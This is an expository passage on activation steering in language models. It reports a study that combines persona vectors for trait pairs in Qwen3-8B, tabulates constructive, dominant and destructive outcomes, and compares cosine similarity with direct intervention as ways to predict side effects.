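Steering towards two traits at once also tests whether angles predict the effects of a change. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of c, adding both moves the reading on each trait by 1 + c times as much as adding that trait's vector alone. Orthogonal traits should therefore not affect each other, and traits with a negative cosine should weaken each other equally. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a report by Kang and colleagues that adding vectors works when they are nearly orthogonal.

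In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026), Zeng, Emami and Choi steered Qwen3-8B toward two traits at once, testing every pair from a set of 19 traits that included optimism, sarcasm, sycophancy and the Big Five. They added the pair's two persona vectors at layer 20, at the highest strength they had used for single traits, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for each trait. They called a pair *constructive* if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In a *dominant* pair, one trait stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points, and in a *destructive* pair, both fell by more than 20.

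They also divided the traits into three that the model expresses without steering, which they call natural, and sixteen that appear mainly when the model is steered.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All 171 pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

All the destructive pairs combined two steerable traits, and a third of the pairs that combined two steerable traits were destructive. One explanation is that the model keeps expressing its natural traits whatever else is added. Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs by type of trait, not angle, so their results do not show whether nearly orthogonal pairs combined better. Comparing each pair's cosine with its outcome would test this without new steering experiments.

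Even so, the 67 dominant pairs are hard to explain by angle alone, because the 1 + c rule treats both traits alike. Differences in length could explain why one trait dominates, since the researchers did not scale the vectors to equal length and a longer vector has more influence on the sum. The length of the sum may matter too. For two vectors of equal length, the sum is 1.41 times as long as either one if they are orthogonal and 1.79 times as long if their cosine is 0.6. A strength that is safe for one trait may therefore be too much for two. This could also explain why the traits often failed to combine although Mueller and colleagues' features had additive effects, but the two studies differ in their models, outcomes and kinds of vector.

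### Choosing between a cosine and an intervention

Cosine similarity is most useful as a first screen. It takes almost no compute once the directions have been found, and a high value is a good reason to measure the second concept when steering the first. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the warmth and empathy directions have a cosine of 0.943, so it makes sense to check empathy when steering towards warmth. Cosine similarity also predicts the effect of steering reasonably well when the outcome is a simple judgement about the steered word, as in the semantic-axes experiments.

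Only an intervention can show that changing a concept has no side effects, or which of two concepts affects the other. Interventions are also needed for long replies, strong steering and combinations of several vectors, because the later layers and the model's own earlier words have more influence on the result in these cases.

Testing a single steering vector directly is practical. In Ong and colleagues' design, measuring its effects on all 67 behaviours takes 20 replies to each of 96 prompts, or 1,920 replies. Their forecast needs 1,288 to 2,039 replies without steering, so it saves little for one vector. But the same replies can be reused for every later vector for that model, while testing a steering vector for each of the 67 behaviours takes about 128,000. Someone with dozens of candidates could use the forecast to choose a few and then steer with those. Recording the effect on the intended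 behaviour alongside the side effects would help them avoid mistaking a weak vector for a selective one.
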